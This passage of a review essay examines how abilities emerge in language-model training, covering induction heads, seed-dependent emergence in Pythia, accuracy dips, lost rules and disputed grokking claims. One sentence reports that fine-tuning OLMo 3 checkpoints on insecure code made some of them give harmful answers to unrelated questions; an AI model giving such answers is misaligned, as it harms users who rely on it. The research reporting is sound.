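Whether real language models learn this way is much less certain. Michaud and colleagues followed the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of increasing size. The loss on some tokens dropped at one size, as the theory predicts, but on most it fell at several sizes. The researchers suggest that these tokens depend on several quanta. That could be right, but an explanation that covers both sudden and gradual improvement is hard to refute. Unlike in the parity experiment, the losses also did not split clearly into one group for tokens the model could handle and another for those it couldn't.

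Others have since revised the model in several ways:

- *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the theory and concludes that networks probably learn quanta gradually and in parallel, instead of finishing one before starting the next.
- *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "Domino" model, in which the number of learned skills grows in proportion to the number of updates. Its predictions seem closer to published scaling laws, although the paper doesn't claim that it describes them fully.
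- *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory usually treats skills as independent, when some may build on others.
- *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) points out that a jump on a task doesn't reveal whether the model has learned one new computation or completed several at once.

The theory remains in use despite these doubts. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a scaling law for training on repeated text. The argument is that more passes over the same corpus can't teach a model rare skills that the corpus doesn't contain.

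Many small improvements can add up to a smooth average loss curve even if the disputed parts of the theory are wrong and abilities are neither indivisible nor learned in a strict order.

### An ability withheld for too long

In all these accounts the ability eventually arrives. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, describes an experiment in which it sometimes didn't. Dong, an independent researcher, trained small models of the Pythia design on plain text that gave them too little reason to form induction heads. After a chosen number of updates, Dong switched them to a mixture in which about half the material was passages of repeated tokens. The results for models with 70 million weights were:

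| Updates on plain text before the switch | Further updates until induction heads formed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 506 |
| 600 | 1,108 |
| 1,200 | 1,115 |
| 3,600 | none formed within 4,400 |

While the models were losing the ability to learn induction, their validation loss fell smoothly from 5.46 to 1.63, so an engineer watching it would have thought training was going well.

The loss of the ability was permanent only for that mixture of text. Induction heads formed when Dong raised the share of repeated passages to 72% or more. They also formed when Dong reset the query and key weights, which determine which tokens a head attends to. This restored learning in all six runs. Resetting the value and output weights, which determine what a head passes on, restored it in none, the same result as resetting nothing. Dong concludes that the heads had become committed to other uses. This fits the finding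 about biographies, where attention patterns that suited the first stage of learning slowed down the next.

This result may not carry over to ordinary pre-training. The published Pythia models formed induction heads on their normal training text, while Dong's models never did on plain text alone, even after 16,000 updates from random initial weights. Dong notes that these runs processed text at a far lower rate than real pre-training. The final loss of 1.63 is also well below the 2.40 nats that a larger transformer reached on the Pile in the *Zoology* study, which suggests the plain text was unusually predictable. More varied text might leave the heads less committed, or commit them sooner.

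Dong explains the results with a theory borrowed from the physics of crystals, which form when enough atoms happen to line up at once. On this account, a circuit appears when all its missing parts fall into place together, and the rate at which this happens is

rate = N × ν × σ(c) × e^(−βK) − D

N is the number of uncommitted places where the circuit could form, ν is how often attempts to form it occur during training, and σ(c) depends on the share c of relevant text. K is the number of missing parts, β is the difficulty of each, and D is the rate at which partly formed circuits fall apart. Long training on other text lowers N, which would explain why induction heads no longer formed.

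In one test of the theory, which used parity problems, Dong trained models that already had some parts of a circuit and measured how long they took to complete it. With three parts missing, the typical wait was 4,550 updates for a three-part circuit, 6,225 for a four-part one and 5,412 for a five-part one. The wait seemed to depend on how many parts were missing and not on the size of the circuit, though the uncertainty in these figures is large.

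The comparison with crystals assumes that, before a circuit forms, training explores the possible arrangements of weights so thoroughly that the circuit is equally likely to form at any moment. Dong acknowledges that nobody has proved this for transformers. Dong found that waiting times were almost fixed for easy tasks and close to random for hard ones, which is consistent with the assumption but doesn't establish it. The assumption also seems to contradict the steady hidden progress that Barak and colleagues found. Dong argues that both can happen, depending on batch size. Large batches reveal the faint signal towards the solution at every update, while in small batches noise hides the signal and when the circuit forms depends on chance.

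The results of the withholding experiment don't depend on the theory, but the experiment is small. Most comparisons use two to six runs, and no model has more than 1.4 billion weights. Larger models also kept the ability to learn for longer. At 70 million weights, the deadline came after about 3,200 updates, but Dong's models had not reached it after 6,000 updates at 160 million weights or after 8,000 at 410 million. No one knows whether a model hundreds of times larger would ever reach such a deadline.

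## What public checkpoints and repeated seeds show

Experiments on synthetic tasks and small models do not settle whether abilities also appear suddenly in ordinary language models. Researchers can check this without training new models, because the developers of Pythia, OLMo and a few other model families have published checkpoints from throughout training. Five sizes of Pythia each have ten runs that differ only in their random seeds, so researchers can also see how much the timing varies by chance.

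Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak (2024), in *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*, tested how well eight sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion weights, repeat a list of words. In the test passage, Mary reads three unrelated nouns, such as "patience, notion, movie", has a cup of coffee and reads the list again. The score is the percentage by which a noun's loss falls from the first list to the second. If the loss on "patience" is 10 nats the first time and 1 nat the second, the score is 90%.

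In models with at least 70 million weights, the score began to rise after about 1 billion tokens, levelled off after about 4 billion, a little over 1% of training, and ended near 100%. The two smallest models took about 20 billion tokens to level off and ended at around 80%. The rise began at about the time induction heads should form. For Pythia's batch and context size, the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted puts that time at about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens.

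The score comes directly from the loss, so an all-or-nothing threshold can't have produced the rise. How steep the rise was is less certain, because Armeni and colleagues tested only three checkpoints between 1 and 4 billion tokens. They also had only one run of each size, so they couldn't tell whether small models are always slower or these two were slow by chance.

### Ten runs of the same model

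*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the repeated runs to measure the role of chance. It tested Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. In the main task, the model is given a string followed by the same string without its last token, and has to supply that token.

A run has the ability, by their definition, if the correct token is the model's most probable one at the final checkpoint. The point of emergence is the earliest update at which this was already true:

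t* = min { t : the most probable next token at update t is the correct one }

The researchers used binary search to find when the capability appeared. They tested a checkpoint in the middle of training, moved to the earlier half if it succeeded or the later half if it failed, and repeated this until they had two neighbouring checkpoints, the first failing and the second succeeding. They dated the capability to the midpoint between the two.

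All ten runs learned the task at both 160 and 410 million weights. Among the smaller models, some runs never learned it, even when others of the same size did. The successful runs learned it at widely varying points in training, though larger models learned it earlier on average. Chance seems to matter less for broader measures. Van der Wal and colleagues, who trained the extra runs, found that language modelling was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

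Binary search works only if a model keeps the ability once it learns it, and Baherwani and colleagues report that theirs did. But a model that learned the task and lost it before the final checkpoint would count as never having learned it. Small Pythia models do lose at least one other ability in this way.

Testing a single string also makes the ability look more all-or-nothing than it is. When the researchers tried several strings, the same model learned to complete them at different times. All ten runs of the model with 410 million weights passed the main test, but only seven could complete every string by the end of training. Accuracy averaged over many strings would therefore rise more gradually than the probability of the right answer on one of them.

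The researchers suspect that a model learns how to copy separately from when to copy. As partial support, they found that the 16 most important attention heads for one string overlapped with those for another by 23% on average, compared with 5% for heads chosen at random. But the overlap varied widely and was only 7% in one run.

### Moving attention patterns to an earlier checkpoint

To find out what had changed when the ability appeared, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first successful checkpoint with the one just before it:

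1. They gave the later model the test input and recorded each head's attention pattern.
2. They gave the earlier model the same input but replaced one head's attention pattern with the later one. They left the model's weights alone and noted how much the probability of the correct token rose.
3. They ranked the heads by this rise and replaced the patterns of the top 16 together.

The earlier model recovered most of the ability when given the later checkpoint's attention patterns. At the earlier checkpoint, two of the important heads spread their attention almost evenly. By the later one, one of them had become a previous-token head and the other attended to the token to be copied. Replacing the pattern of any single head was not enough, and replacing more of them raised the probability further.

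This experiment gives causal evidence from real language models for the theory that attention is the slow part to learn, because the earlier model's other weights could already turn the right attention into the right answer. The size of the effect is probably overstated, since the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same input they used to measure the recovery. The two checkpoints are also adjacent, so the experiment shows only what the model lacked shortly before it succeeded. Other parts may have been missing 20,000 updates earlier.

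The method worked on three more tasks: completing a word that had already occurred, continuing a numbered list, and choosing the right name in a sentence about two people. Even small models learned early to complete the repeated word. In most runs, models about the size of GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights, never learned to choose the right name.

Baherwani and colleagues also trained their own models, each with 160 million weights, on 10 billion tokens of web text. These models learned to complete repeated words, but none learned the string task. The researchers suggest that the different training text may be responsible. The runs may also have been too short, since the similar-sized model that Lv and colleagues trained improved sharply on random strings only after 10 billion tokens.

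### Sparse patterns and long inputs

There is no single correct attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues built a task that has one. The input x is a list of S random bits, and the model has to output another list y of the same length:

y = Ax mod 2

A is a fixed table of zeros and ones with s ones in each row, so each output bit is a separate sparse parity problem with s relevant input bits.

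With S = 16 and s = 3, the loss of a one-layer transformer stayed flat for long stretches and fell in steps, and the model learned one output bit at each step. In one step that the researchers examined closely, two heads simultaneously narrowed their attention to the relevant input bits. Runs with different seeds learned the output bits in different orders.

The task's difficulty depended on the length of the input and the share of its bits that affected each output. With 8 input bits, the model learned every pattern within 10,000 updates. With 16, it had the most trouble when each output depended on about half of the bits. With 32, it learned almost nothing except the two simplest cases, in which an output depends on one bit or on all of them. The number of possible patterns grows similarly, from 70 ways to choose half of 8 bits to 12,870 for 16 bits and about 600 million for 32.

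When the researchers added a bonus to the attention on the correct bits, the model learned even the hardest 16-bit pattern in under 1,000 updates. They conclude that finding the attention pattern is the bottleneck. But the bonus also reveals which bits matter, and finding those bits is the hard part of learning parity for any network, with or without attention.

A second task, predicting the next state of a row of cells, separates the two better. Each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous state, so the pattern is equally simple at any row length, but a longer row has more places to look. Without the bonus, longer rows had longer plateaus, and with 512 cells the model made no progress in 10,000 updates. With the bonus, the plateau lasted about 100 updates regardless of length.

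More attention heads helped in both tasks. The researchers suggest that each head searches for the pattern independently, which could explain why larger Pythia models learn to copy sooner. But larger Pythia models also tend to have more layers, and adding layers made the parity task harder. The patterns in both tasks also depend on position, while an induction head must locate its target by content, so the numbers may not apply to copying.

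### Two groups of outcomes

If chance decides whether a run learns an ability, the results of many runs should fall into two groups. Zhao and colleagues found two such groups when they trained about 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. As the models got larger, the share of successful runs grew fairly steadily, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trains only one model of each size is also likely to see a jump, and the size at which it appears depends partly on luck.

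They found the same split in Qwen2.5, a pre-trained language model with half a billion weights. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, then continued training on a mixture of news text and questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU. They did this 80 times with different seeds. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some models scored close to zero and others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The low-scoring models had not relearned to answer with one of the given letters, so the split mostly concerns answer format rather than knowledge. When questions made up more than 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or above.

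The runs still split into two groups when Zhao and colleagues measured loss on the MMLU questions instead of accuracy. The distribution of training losses across the 80 runs, however, had one smooth peak. The failed runs could all lie on the higher side of that peak, so training loss may still be related to the split, but any difference was too small to separate the two groups.

A model can also fail because it has learned a different rule. Zhao and colleagues trained small models on examples that fitted two rules for turning a statement into a question. Most six-layer models scored 100% on sentences where the rules give different results, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

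### Worse than chance while the loss falls

An ability can also get worse while the average loss improves. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found this in *Copying Before Suppression*, using a test called indirect object identification. The model reads an unfinished sentence that names Mary and John, then names John a second time as the person handing over a drink, and stops just before the recipient's name. It should predict "Mary" as the next word. It passes if it gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", so guessing scores 50%.

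The accuracy of Pythia with 160 million weights started near 50%, fell to 31.7% at update 2,000, then recovered and ended close to 100%. Over the same period, its loss on a fixed sample of text fell at every checkpoint, from 3.734 nats at update 1,000 to 2.677 at update 10,000. The loss fell fastest, by 0.59 nats, in the thousand updates before accuracy reached its lowest point.

Dahiya and Blondin attribute the dip to two skills that develop at different times. Early in training, a group of heads copies the repeated name, which makes "John" more likely. To check this, they replaced the heads' output with its average on sentences without a repeated name, and "Mary" became more likely relative to "John". When they changed the name the heads read at the first "John", the heads made the new name more likely instead.

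In the finished model, another head attends to the second "John" and lowers the probability of that name. This suppressing head did almost nothing at the low point and became active as accuracy recovered:

| Update | Average loss (nats) | Suppressing head's attention to the second "John" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.734 | 2% |
| 2,000 | 3.140 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 2.964 | 85% |
| 5,000 | 2.801 | 69% |

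The researchers then copied the finished head's weights into the model from update 2,000. Changing this one head out of 144 raised accuracy from 31.7% to 68.7%. The model evidently learns to repeat names first and learns later when not to. Dahiya and Blondin don't know why the skills come in this order, but they suggest that suppressing repetition may be useful only after the model has started repeating names. That would also explain why the loss keeps falling, since copying names helps with most text and the sentences where it leads to a wrong prediction are rare.

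The dip is more consistent across runs than the timing of string copying. It appeared in all nine additional runs the researchers tested at this size, with lowest scores between 14.7% and 36.3%. They also found that two GPT-2 models and OLMo favored the wrong name early in training. A test of subject-verb agreement showed no comparable reversal.

"Worse than chance" refers only to the choice between the two names. At the low point, the model gave "John" a probability of about 2.4% and "Mary" about 1.2%, and on 98.7% of the sentences its most probable next token was neither name. At the end of training, Dahiya and Blondin's model passes this two-name comparison nearly every time, but most runs of about this size fail Baherwani and colleagues' stricter test, which requires "Mary" to be the most probable of all tokens.

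### A rule learned and then lost

Some abilities disappear and don't return. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained a model with 11.5 million weights on web text and tested it on openings such as "Sue cried because", where "she" should be more probable than "he". Accuracy on these openings reached 94% by update 925 but was close to zero by update 3,500. On openings such as "Tom cried because", where "he" is right, the model ended at 100%. The mixture of training text had not changed, and the loss curve did not show the drop in accuracy because the rule affects too few tokens to move the average visibly.

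According to Li and Sreedhar, the model lost the rule because its general preference for "he" grew strong enough to outweigh the name. The web text contains "he" more often than "she". The rule survived in none of the nine runs on web text, but it survived in all nine runs on simple children's stories, where "she" follows girls' names much more often.

The two collections differ in many other ways, so the researchers also edited the stories. When they changed every "she" after a girl's name to "he", the pronoun rule failed in all three runs. They also tested the rule that "an" comes before a vowel. As they changed more instances of "an" to "a", accuracy fell from 96% to 67%, 49%, 29%, 13% and finally 0%. But adding sentences with girls' names and "she" to the web text did not save the pronoun rule, even at three times their frequency in the stories.

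The evidence that the small web model ever had the rule is weaker. Its accuracy on "Tom" sentences was still rising while its accuracy on "Sue" sentences fell. A model that first favoured "she" after any name and later favoured "he" would produce the same two curves. Also, while the model was passing the test, a simple classifier applied to its internal state could tell girls' names from boys' only 50% to 64% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

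Published models provide better evidence on this point. The rule appeared early in every Pythia model tested, from 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, and in the one-billion-weight OLMo model. It then faded in the smallest Pythia models, most of all in the one with 70 million weights, while their accuracy on the "Tom" sentences stayed near 100% throughout. It survived in models with 410 million weights or more.

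Li and Sreedhar recorded their predictions before looking at the results. Of 42 predictions, 22 were right, 12 were wrong, and 8 could not be scored because a control had failed. The wrong predictions include both of those from their theory of how frequent the supporting examples must be. Frequency clearly affects whether a rule survives, but nobody can yet calculate the necessary frequency in advance.

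### Gaps between checkpoints and the choice of tasks

Much of the change happens between a handful of Pythia's early checkpoints. Dahiya and Blondin trained a separate model with 160 million weights and saved it every 50 updates around the dip in accuracy. Its accuracy was lowest at update 2,850, compared with update 2,000 in the published model. Part of the difference may be due to chance, but the published model's true low point could also be several hundred updates from the nearest checkpoint. Wide gaps between checkpoints also make it harder to find internal measurements that change shortly before an ability appears.

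What looks like a jump between two neighbouring checkpoints could have been a gradual change, because the gap between them is twice as long as the entire training of the models that Aoyama and colleagues used to study how induction heads form.

Researchers also tend to pick tasks on which others have already seen a sudden change or found a specific circuit, such as repeated strings, numbered lists and the sentence about Mary and John. These tasks are useful for studying how a jump happens, but not for estimating what share of a model's abilities arrive in jumps. Most of this evidence comes from Pythia, whose models share one corpus and one batch size. The sets of ten runs stop at 410 million weights, so there is no comparable measure of how much results vary by chance in models of the size people use.

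### Random dates and a stable order

Different models learn abilities in much the same order, even if the date of each ability depends on chance. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* compares ten models with 410 million to 13 billion weights from the Pythia, OLMo and LLM360 projects. It uses 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, putting a verb into its "-ing" form or translating a word, and 38 combinations, such as translating a word and then writing it in capitals. The paper counts a task as learned when a model first gets 80% of the answers exactly right.

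The models learned the tasks in a similar order. Copying came first, followed by switching between capital and small letters, then changing word forms, then translation, and finally harder reasoning and most combined tasks. The rank correlation between two models, which is 1 if they learned everything in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64. In 54 of 76 comparisons between a combined task and its components, the model learned both components first, as expected. In 19 it learned the combined task before one of the components, and in 3 before both.

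The agreement depends on the threshold for counting a task as learned. When the threshold was half of a model's own best score on the task, the average correlation fell to 0.53, and for one pair of models it was only 0.09. The paper argues that this relative threshold is misleading because a weak model can reach half of a very poor score early. That objection is fair, but under the fixed threshold, all tasks that a model never learns tie for last place, so two models agree partly because both fail at the same hard tasks.

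Random dates and a stable order are compatible as long as the abilities are far enough apart. Suppose the date of each ability varies independently from run to run, typically by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. If one ability usually takes 1.2 times as much text as another, the two will swap places in about 40% of runs. If it takes ten times as much, they will swap in fewer than one run in a thousand. (The factor of 1.6 is only an illustration, and the dates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.)

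The order study could detect only the larger differences in timing, because it used about 20 checkpoints per model, covering up to a trillion tokens. The paper gives the gap between checkpoints as roughly 20 billion tokens, though 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion would be 50 billion apart. Either gap is longer than the period in which Pythia models learned to repeat Mary's list of nouns. A model could learn to copy at 2 billion tokens or at 15 billion, and copying would still come first in the study's order.

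The order should also be stable when one skill depends on another. The dip in the naming test, which Dahiya and Blondin trace to copying that develops before suppression, appeared in every run they tested. In the parity task, the output bits were equally difficult and did not depend on one another, and the order in which they were learned changed with the seed. The ten runs of each Pythia size would allow a direct test on language. If this account is right, copying and translation should appear in the same order across runs, but the order of two translation tasks should often vary.

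## Tests for delayed generalization in grammar and benchmark tasks

Copying random strings is a narrow ability, so a delay in learning it would matter much more if broader abilities also came late. Two research groups have looked for such a delay, one in benchmark questions and one in grammar, and both compare their results to grokking.

In *Grokking in Pretraining?* (2026), the conference version of their 2025 paper, Li, Fan and Zhou studied OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights. Each of its layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The researchers took ten checkpoints, the first at update 5,000 and the rest about 120,000 updates apart. For maths, code, commonsense and chemistry, they tracked the model's loss on 10,000 samples of its training text and its accuracy on a benchmark. They report that benchmark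 scores start to rise steadily only after the model has memorized enough text in the subject, and that maths and code require more memorized text than commonsense and chemistry.

### What counts as memorized

A sample counts as memorized from a given checkpoint if its loss ℓ meets two conditions there and at every later checkpoint t:

ℓ(t) ≤ ε  and  |ℓ(t) − ℓ(T)| ≤ δ

A sample qualifies when its loss is below a threshold ε and within δ of its value at the final checkpoint, T. Li and colleagues set δ to 0.05 nats and chose ε separately for each subject so that 20% to 25% of the samples would qualify before the end of training.

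"Memorized" is too strong a word for samples that meet this definition. For chemistry, the researchers tried values of ε between 1.5 and 2.0 nats. At a loss of 2.0 nats, the model typically gives the right token a probability of 14%, which is too low for it to recite the passage. It may not even have trained on the passage yet, since some samples qualify at update 5,000, less than half a percent of the way through a run that uses most text only once. The researchers acknowledge that a low loss on text the model hasn't trained on doesn't come from overfitting or repetition. In effect, the definition selects the fifth or quarter of the text that was easy to predict and whose loss stopped changing early. The loss on the other samples may still have been falling.

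The paper dates benchmark questions in a similar way. A question counts as learned from the first checkpoint after which the model gets it wrong at most once. The paper then groups the text samples and the questions separately by date, and pairs the groups one to one to make each pair as similar in meaning as possible. It plots four pairs, all from maths. In each one, the loss on the text levels off before accuracy on the questions jumps.

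### How much delay the selection alone would produce

The curves would have this shape even if the text were unrelated to the questions. The researchers chose the text because its loss had leveled off by one point in training, and the questions because the model began answering them reliably at another. Whenever the second point is later, the plot shows a flat loss followed by a jump in accuracy.

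The size of the delay could still be informative. For comparison, the last column below shows the average delay if each text group had been paired with a question group drawn at random from the nine checkpoints before the final one. All figures are in thousands of updates.

| Loss on text settled | Answers became reliable | Reported delay | Average delay with random pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 125 | 120 | 486 |
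| 125 | 490 | 365 | 366 |
| 245 | 615 | 370 | 246 |
| 370 | 855 | 485 | 121 |

The reported delays average 335,000 updates, and the random ones average 305,000. Most of the delay therefore comes from looking at text that settled early. Li and colleagues say they focused on those groups because early settling leaves more checkpoints to study afterwards. That is reasonable for studying what happens next, but not for measuring a delay.

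One-to-one pairing creates another problem. If the text groups and question groups cover the same nine dates, the delays over all nine pairs must add up to zero. The four plotted pairs have a combined delay of 1.34 million updates, so in the other five, the model would have to start answering the questions reliably an average of 268,000 updates before its loss on the text settled. The sum could differ from zero if some dates had no question group.

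The pattern across the rows is harder to attribute to chance. Random pairing would give shorter delays for text that settled later, but the reported delays get longer. The four question dates are also in the same order as the text dates, which has a 1 in 24 probability of happening by chance. The pairing may well reflect a real relationship, but it could simply be that easy text resembles easy questions. A better test would re-pair the groups at random many times and compare the results in all four subjects.

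The measured delays also depend on the method. A higher ε makes text count as memorized sooner, which lengthens the delay. The checkpoints are so far apart that the first pair's delay of 120,000 updates could be anything from almost nothing to 125,000.

### Fine-tuning before the test

OLMoE's raw checkpoints follow instructions poorly, so Li and colleagues fine-tuned each one before testing it. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Each fine-tuning run made three passes over a set of instructions or worked problems in the subject.

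Fine-tuning could add ability, since a checkpoint might learn some maths from the worked problems. It could also hide ability that a checkpoint already has, if the checkpoint doesn't learn the answer format. Muckatira and colleagues object that the results may therefore not reflect pre-training alone. Doubling the rank of the added weights (a measure of their capacity) hardly changed Li's correlations for commonsense questions, but both versions were fine-tuned, so the comparison doesn't show what the results would be without fine-tuning.

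Results from other models give some support to the finding that maths and code improve late. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open model for maths and search, describes tests of 54 checkpoints from 0.04 to 4.19 trillion training tokens, without any fine-tuning. Scores on every benchmark rose over the run, but at different rates. Scores on code and the harder maths tests were still rising late in training, by 7 points on the programming test HumanEval and by 15 on GSM-Symbolic, although the GSM-Symbolic figure is based on only 50 questions.

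Evidence also suggests that the same fine-tuning can affect checkpoints of one model differently. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 checkpoints on insecure code, which can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Some checkpoints became more likely to choose harmful answers and others slightly less likely.

Their main finding makes it hard to say when some abilities appear. One of their prompts contains arithmetic problems whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, and then asks for 68 − 60. A model that continues the sequence answers 4, and one that does the subtraction answers 8. On this test, OLMo 3 with 32 billion weights scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its pre-training loss and its scores on ten common datasets showed no such swings.

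Wen and colleagues saw the same instability in the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create it. A single further update left these probabilities almost unchanged, so the instability was not jitter from one update to the next either. They conjecture that circuits for the general rule compete for limited capacity with circuits for shallow patterns, and that the most recent training text determines which ones prevail. Whatever their cause, the swings are a problem for any study that assigns each ability a single point in training when it was learned. Li's rule excludes a question if the model gets it wrong more than once after learning it, and checkpoints 120,000 updates apart would miss many reversals.

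### Do the experts reorganize after the loss settles?

A router's choices are easy to record, so Li and colleagues defined two measures to look for changes inside OLMoE that occurred after the loss on a sample had settled.

Pathway distance measures how differently the model routes two samples through its experts. For each layer, the researchers list the experts a sample uses most, in order, until the list accounts for 70% of the routing weight. They join the lists into one string, such as "3,1,5-…-9,1", and count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sample's string into the other's. After the loss settled, the average distance between samples from the same subject fell, so the model was sending related texts through more similar sets of experts. The change was small, with the plotted distances for all subjects together lying between about 525 and 555. Distances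 between maths and code samples showed no steady fall, which is evidence against a general drift in the router.

Pathway consistency describes a single sample and compares the router's choices in neighbouring layers:

C = 1 − average of (cosine similarity between neighbouring layers / its largest value)

Under the printed formula, C increases as routing becomes less smooth, but the paper reports that C rises with accuracy and interprets this as smoother routing. Either the formula or the interpretation must have the wrong sign.

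Both measures track benchmark accuracy closely. The correlations run from −0.93 to −0.98 for distance and from 0.92 to 0.99 for consistency, compared with −0.07 to 0.79 for training loss. The researchers conclude that routing can show how well a model generalizes without benchmark tests.

However, they calculated these correlations only over checkpoints after accuracy began its sustained rise. The printed rank correlations match samples of just four checkpoints for maths and chemistry, five for commonsense and six for code. With so few points, any two quantities that change steadily over training will correlate almost perfectly. The number of updates would probably predict accuracy about as well as the routing does, but the paper does not make that comparison. A routing measure would be more convincing if it could identify the better of two models trained for equally long, or show that a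 run had stopped improving.

Li and colleagues found the same trends in a model with 55 million weights, which they trained on about 25 billion tokens and tested without fine-tuning. This addresses the objection about fine-tuning, at least for the correlations, but not the objection about steady trends. They also proved a bound that links simpler routing to better generalization. The proof assumes a one-layer model whose router never changes, so it can't explain why OLMoE's routing changed during training.

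### Familiar phrases before unfamiliar ones

Muckatira and colleagues made a closer comparison by using the same kind of question for both groups. They trained Llama-style models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights on web text and tested them every 100 updates on BLiMP's pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences.

The researchers extracted from each pair the shortest phrase that contains the error and the context needed to recognize it, along with its correct counterpart. For "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches", the phrases are "this sketch" and "this sketches". A pair counted as exposed if either phrase appeared word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise. The lag is the number of updates between the model reaching 80% accuracy on the exposed pairs and reaching it on the unexposed pairs.

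Any two groups of sentences might differ by accident. As a control, the researchers divided the same pairs at random 1,000 times, keeping the group sizes, and counted how often a random split gave a lag at least as long. The results for the model with 60 million weights were:

| Grammatical phenomenon | Exposed and unexposed pairs | Lag in each run (updates) | Runs with a significant lag |
|---|---|---|---|
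| Determiner–noun agreement 1 | 873 and 127 | 500, 200, 100 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner–noun agreement 2 | 883 and 117 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject–verb agreement 1 | 383 and 617 | 500, 300, 400 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject–verb agreement 2 | 476 and 524 | 300, 900, threshold not reached | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past participles | 234 and 766 | 500, 600, 500 | 3 of 3 |
| "There" with raising predicates | 254 and 681 | 500, 400, 400 | 3 of 3 |

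Five of the six phenomena showed a significant lag in at least two runs. The exposed group also generally came first in the smaller and larger models.

These six sets remained after the researchers filtered BLiMP's 67 sets of sentences. They dropped 19 because the models did well on them almost at once and 27 because accuracy never reached 80%. They dropped others because the error depended on the whole sentence, because there were too few exposed pairs, or because the unexposed group never reached 80%. The paper's text and table give different counts for one of these steps. None of the filters required the exposed group to be faster, so the filtering did not guarantee that result. But because the sets were filtered, "five of six" is not an estimate of how common such lags are in grammar.

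The runs covered only very early training, lasting 2,000 updates, or about 200 million tokens. The training loss was still falling steeply, from 7.59 nats at update 100 to 4.00 at the end. The lags of 100 to 900 updates correspond to roughly 10 to 90 million tokens, compared with a delay of 10 billion tokens in Lv's copying runs.

A lag can also reflect a small difference in accuracy. In one run, accuracy on the unexposed "there" sentences reached 70% at update 800, 75% at 1,100 and 80% at 1,400. If the exposed group reached 80% about 400 or 500 updates earlier, when the unexposed group was already above 70%, the gap was roughly ten points, compared with nearly 100 in the original grokking experiment.

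Exposure may not be the cause of the lag either. A phrase that appears in 200 million tokens probably consists of common words, and a model learns common words first. The random splits match the groups in size but not in word frequency, so they can't rule out word frequency as the cause. The definition of exposure also covers the whole run, so a pair counts as exposed even if its phrase first appears after the model has passed the 80% mark. A pair also counts if only the unacceptable phrase appeared, which would hardly help the model prefer the acceptable one. A fairer test would match the splits for word frequency and count exposure only up to each checkpoint.

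Some other measurements suggest that the models were learning grammar and not just vocabulary. On the first kind of determiner–noun agreement, accuracy was only 17% at update 200, below the 50% expected from guessing, and reached 70% by update 500. The difference in log probability between the two sentences rose from −2.34 to +0.23 over the same period, so scoring does not explain the improvement. In one head, the share of the noun's attention on its determiner rose by 0.81 between update 100 and the point where the unexposed group reached 80%. The training loss fell smoothly throughout.

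### The dispute over the word "grokking"

Li's group uses "grokking" for a benchmark gain that comes long after the loss on related training text has leveled off. Muckatira's group objects that this definition doesn't use a held-out set of comparable examples, and describes its own result as an analogue of grokking. Nanda and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the loss on held-out examples first gets worse while the training loss improves, and neither Li's study nor Muckatira's shows this pattern.

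Other researchers doubt that grokking in the strict sense has much to do with large models, because it seems to require unusual training set-ups. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) varied the training settings of small networks and found four outcomes. A network could generalize without a long delay, generalize late (grokking), memorize the training examples without generalizing, or fail to learn even the training examples. Changing the settings can avoid grokking. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that on addition modulo 97, grokking occurs only within a narrow range of weight decay, and that too much or too little prevents generalization.

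*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* argues that grokking is not a practical concern in training frontier models. It notes that the effect generally weakens as datasets grow, and that researchers who produced it outside small algorithmic tasks did so by greatly enlarging the initial weights.

*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) starts from similar observations but reaches a different conclusion. It conjectures that grokking is a fundamental process that is normally hidden because models learn faster from large datasets, and that it becomes visible when researchers remove data and choose special settings. This may be true of the small tasks the paper studied, but if the delay disappears whenever there is enough data, grokking can't explain a delay in pre-training on trillions of tokens.

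The critics' account of the mechanism is better supported, but late abilities can have other causes. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) points out that fitting the training data, learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy are separate events, and that the gaps between them can have different causes even when the curves look similar. In the simple model it analyses, test accuracy can stay below a target even after the model has nearly learned the useful feature, because the model has also fitted irrelevant details. A late rise in accuracy therefore doesn't show when the model learned that feature.

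Li's results show that OLMoE kept improving at answering questions, as measured after light fine-tuning, when its loss on some of the easiest related text had stopped changing. This would be expected if hard questions take longer to learn than easy text, and explaining it doesn't require "grokking", a special transition from memorizing to generalizing. Muckatira's results show that small models apply a grammatical rule somewhat earlier to phrases that occur in their training text than to phrases that don't. This happened while the average loss was still falling quickly, so it is evidence that the average hides the timing of individual abilities, but not that models learn grammar after the loss has levelled off.

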